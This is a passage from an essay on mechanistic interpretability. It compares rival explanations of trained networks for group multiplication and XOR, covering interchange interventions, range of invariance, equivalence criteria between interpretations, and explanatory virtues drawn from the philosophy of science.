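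Later papers still draw on both earlier accounts. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) uses Chughtai and colleagues' three steps and extends them to operations that do not form a group. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses approximate cosets to describe networks that perform modular addition. If approximate cosets count, the comparison with addition modulo 53 is weaker evidence against Stander and colleagues' account, since a group without useful exact cosets might still have approximate ones.

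### When several accounts pass every test

Even with the right interventions, more than one account may fit the results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried only two candidate algorithms, and each achieved an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent in several different sets of neurons. They also found many circuits that compute XOR without error, and several consistent interpretations of each circuit.

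Méloux and colleagues match each variable to a group of neurons and assign ranges of activations to 0 or 1, so these ties don't depend on the flexible conversions that Sutter and colleagues studied.

Range of invariance can break some of these ties. XOR has only four inputs, so swapping the activations for one variable gives 16 combinations of base and source. Accounts that pass all 16 may still differ on what happens when we change several variables at once, or set a neuron to a value that no input produces. Some assignments leave certain activations without a value. An account that correctly covers those activations as well holds over a wider range. As with language models, how much the extra interventions matter depends on what we want to know.

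Other ties will remain, such as when two accounts cite different neurons and each correctly predicts what happens when we change its own variables. Both then meet the minimum for an explanation, and neither range of invariance contains the other. Hitchcock and Woodward can accept such ties, just as they could accept both pregnancy and thrombosis as explanations of the same embolism. The ties are a problem only for those who expect a network to have a single correct explanation.

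Two accounts can differ only in wording. For example, one may have a variable for whether both inputs are 1, while the other has a variable for whether at least one input is 0. If the rest of the second account reverses the values to match, the two make the same prediction about every swap. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes as a general criterion that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

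They test for equivalence by comparing the internal activations of many networks, without having to describe the algorithm first. To test the method, they wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Their measure is 1 if the activations cannot be used to tell two sets of networks apart. It averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, but only 0.01 between those four and the two that count. It was significantly high for networks that shared an algorithm.

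By this criterion, the matrix and coset accounts are rivals rather than equivalent descriptions, even though trained S5 networks have the neuron-level properties that both describe. A network that adds modulo 53 can use matrices that represent rotations, but it has no useful exact cosets. Wu and colleagues also give examples of values for single neurons that fit one description and not the other.

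### Other criteria for choosing

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this dispute to motivate a list of explanatory virtues, which they treat as signs that an explanation is true. Jaburi is also an author of the account based on sets of points. The list draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science:

- **Bayesian:** the explanation makes the data probable, restricts what we could observe, and was plausible beforehand.
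- **Kuhnian:** it is consistent and simple, and it succeeds with data that were not available when someone proposed it.
- **Deutschian:** it is testable and hard to vary, so that small changes make it fit worse or become more complex.
- **Law-based:** it appeals to general laws or universal principles.

If the data are just the network's answers, their probability cannot help us choose between the three accounts, since all three predict them. Several of the other virtues favour Wu and colleagues' account. It restricts the scores of wrong candidates more tightly than the coset account does. It is also harder to vary, because giving one neuron different numbers undermines the argument that the right answer always gets the highest score. In the coset account, we could change those numbers freely as long as the contributions still cancelled. Simplicity is less decisive, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi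 list three measures of it and note that different forms of simplicity may rank explanations differently.

The matrix account does better under the law-based criterion, because its three steps apply to every finite group. Again, this is an advantage in scope, not depth.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider proofs of accuracy promising because they reflect many of these virtues at once. An account does better under such proofs if it is both close to the real network and quick to check. The time saved here is modest, even before counting the work of finding the right points and numbers for each network.

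The two approaches mostly agree about Wu and colleagues' account, but for different reasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory virtues help researchers judge which account is likely to be true before anyone has done the decisive experiment. Range of invariance ranks only accounts that already meet the minimum. If swapping Q's contribution lowered the scores by the same amount regardless of the new m, Wu and colleagues' account would be wrong about the hidden layer, no matter how precise and hard to vary it is.
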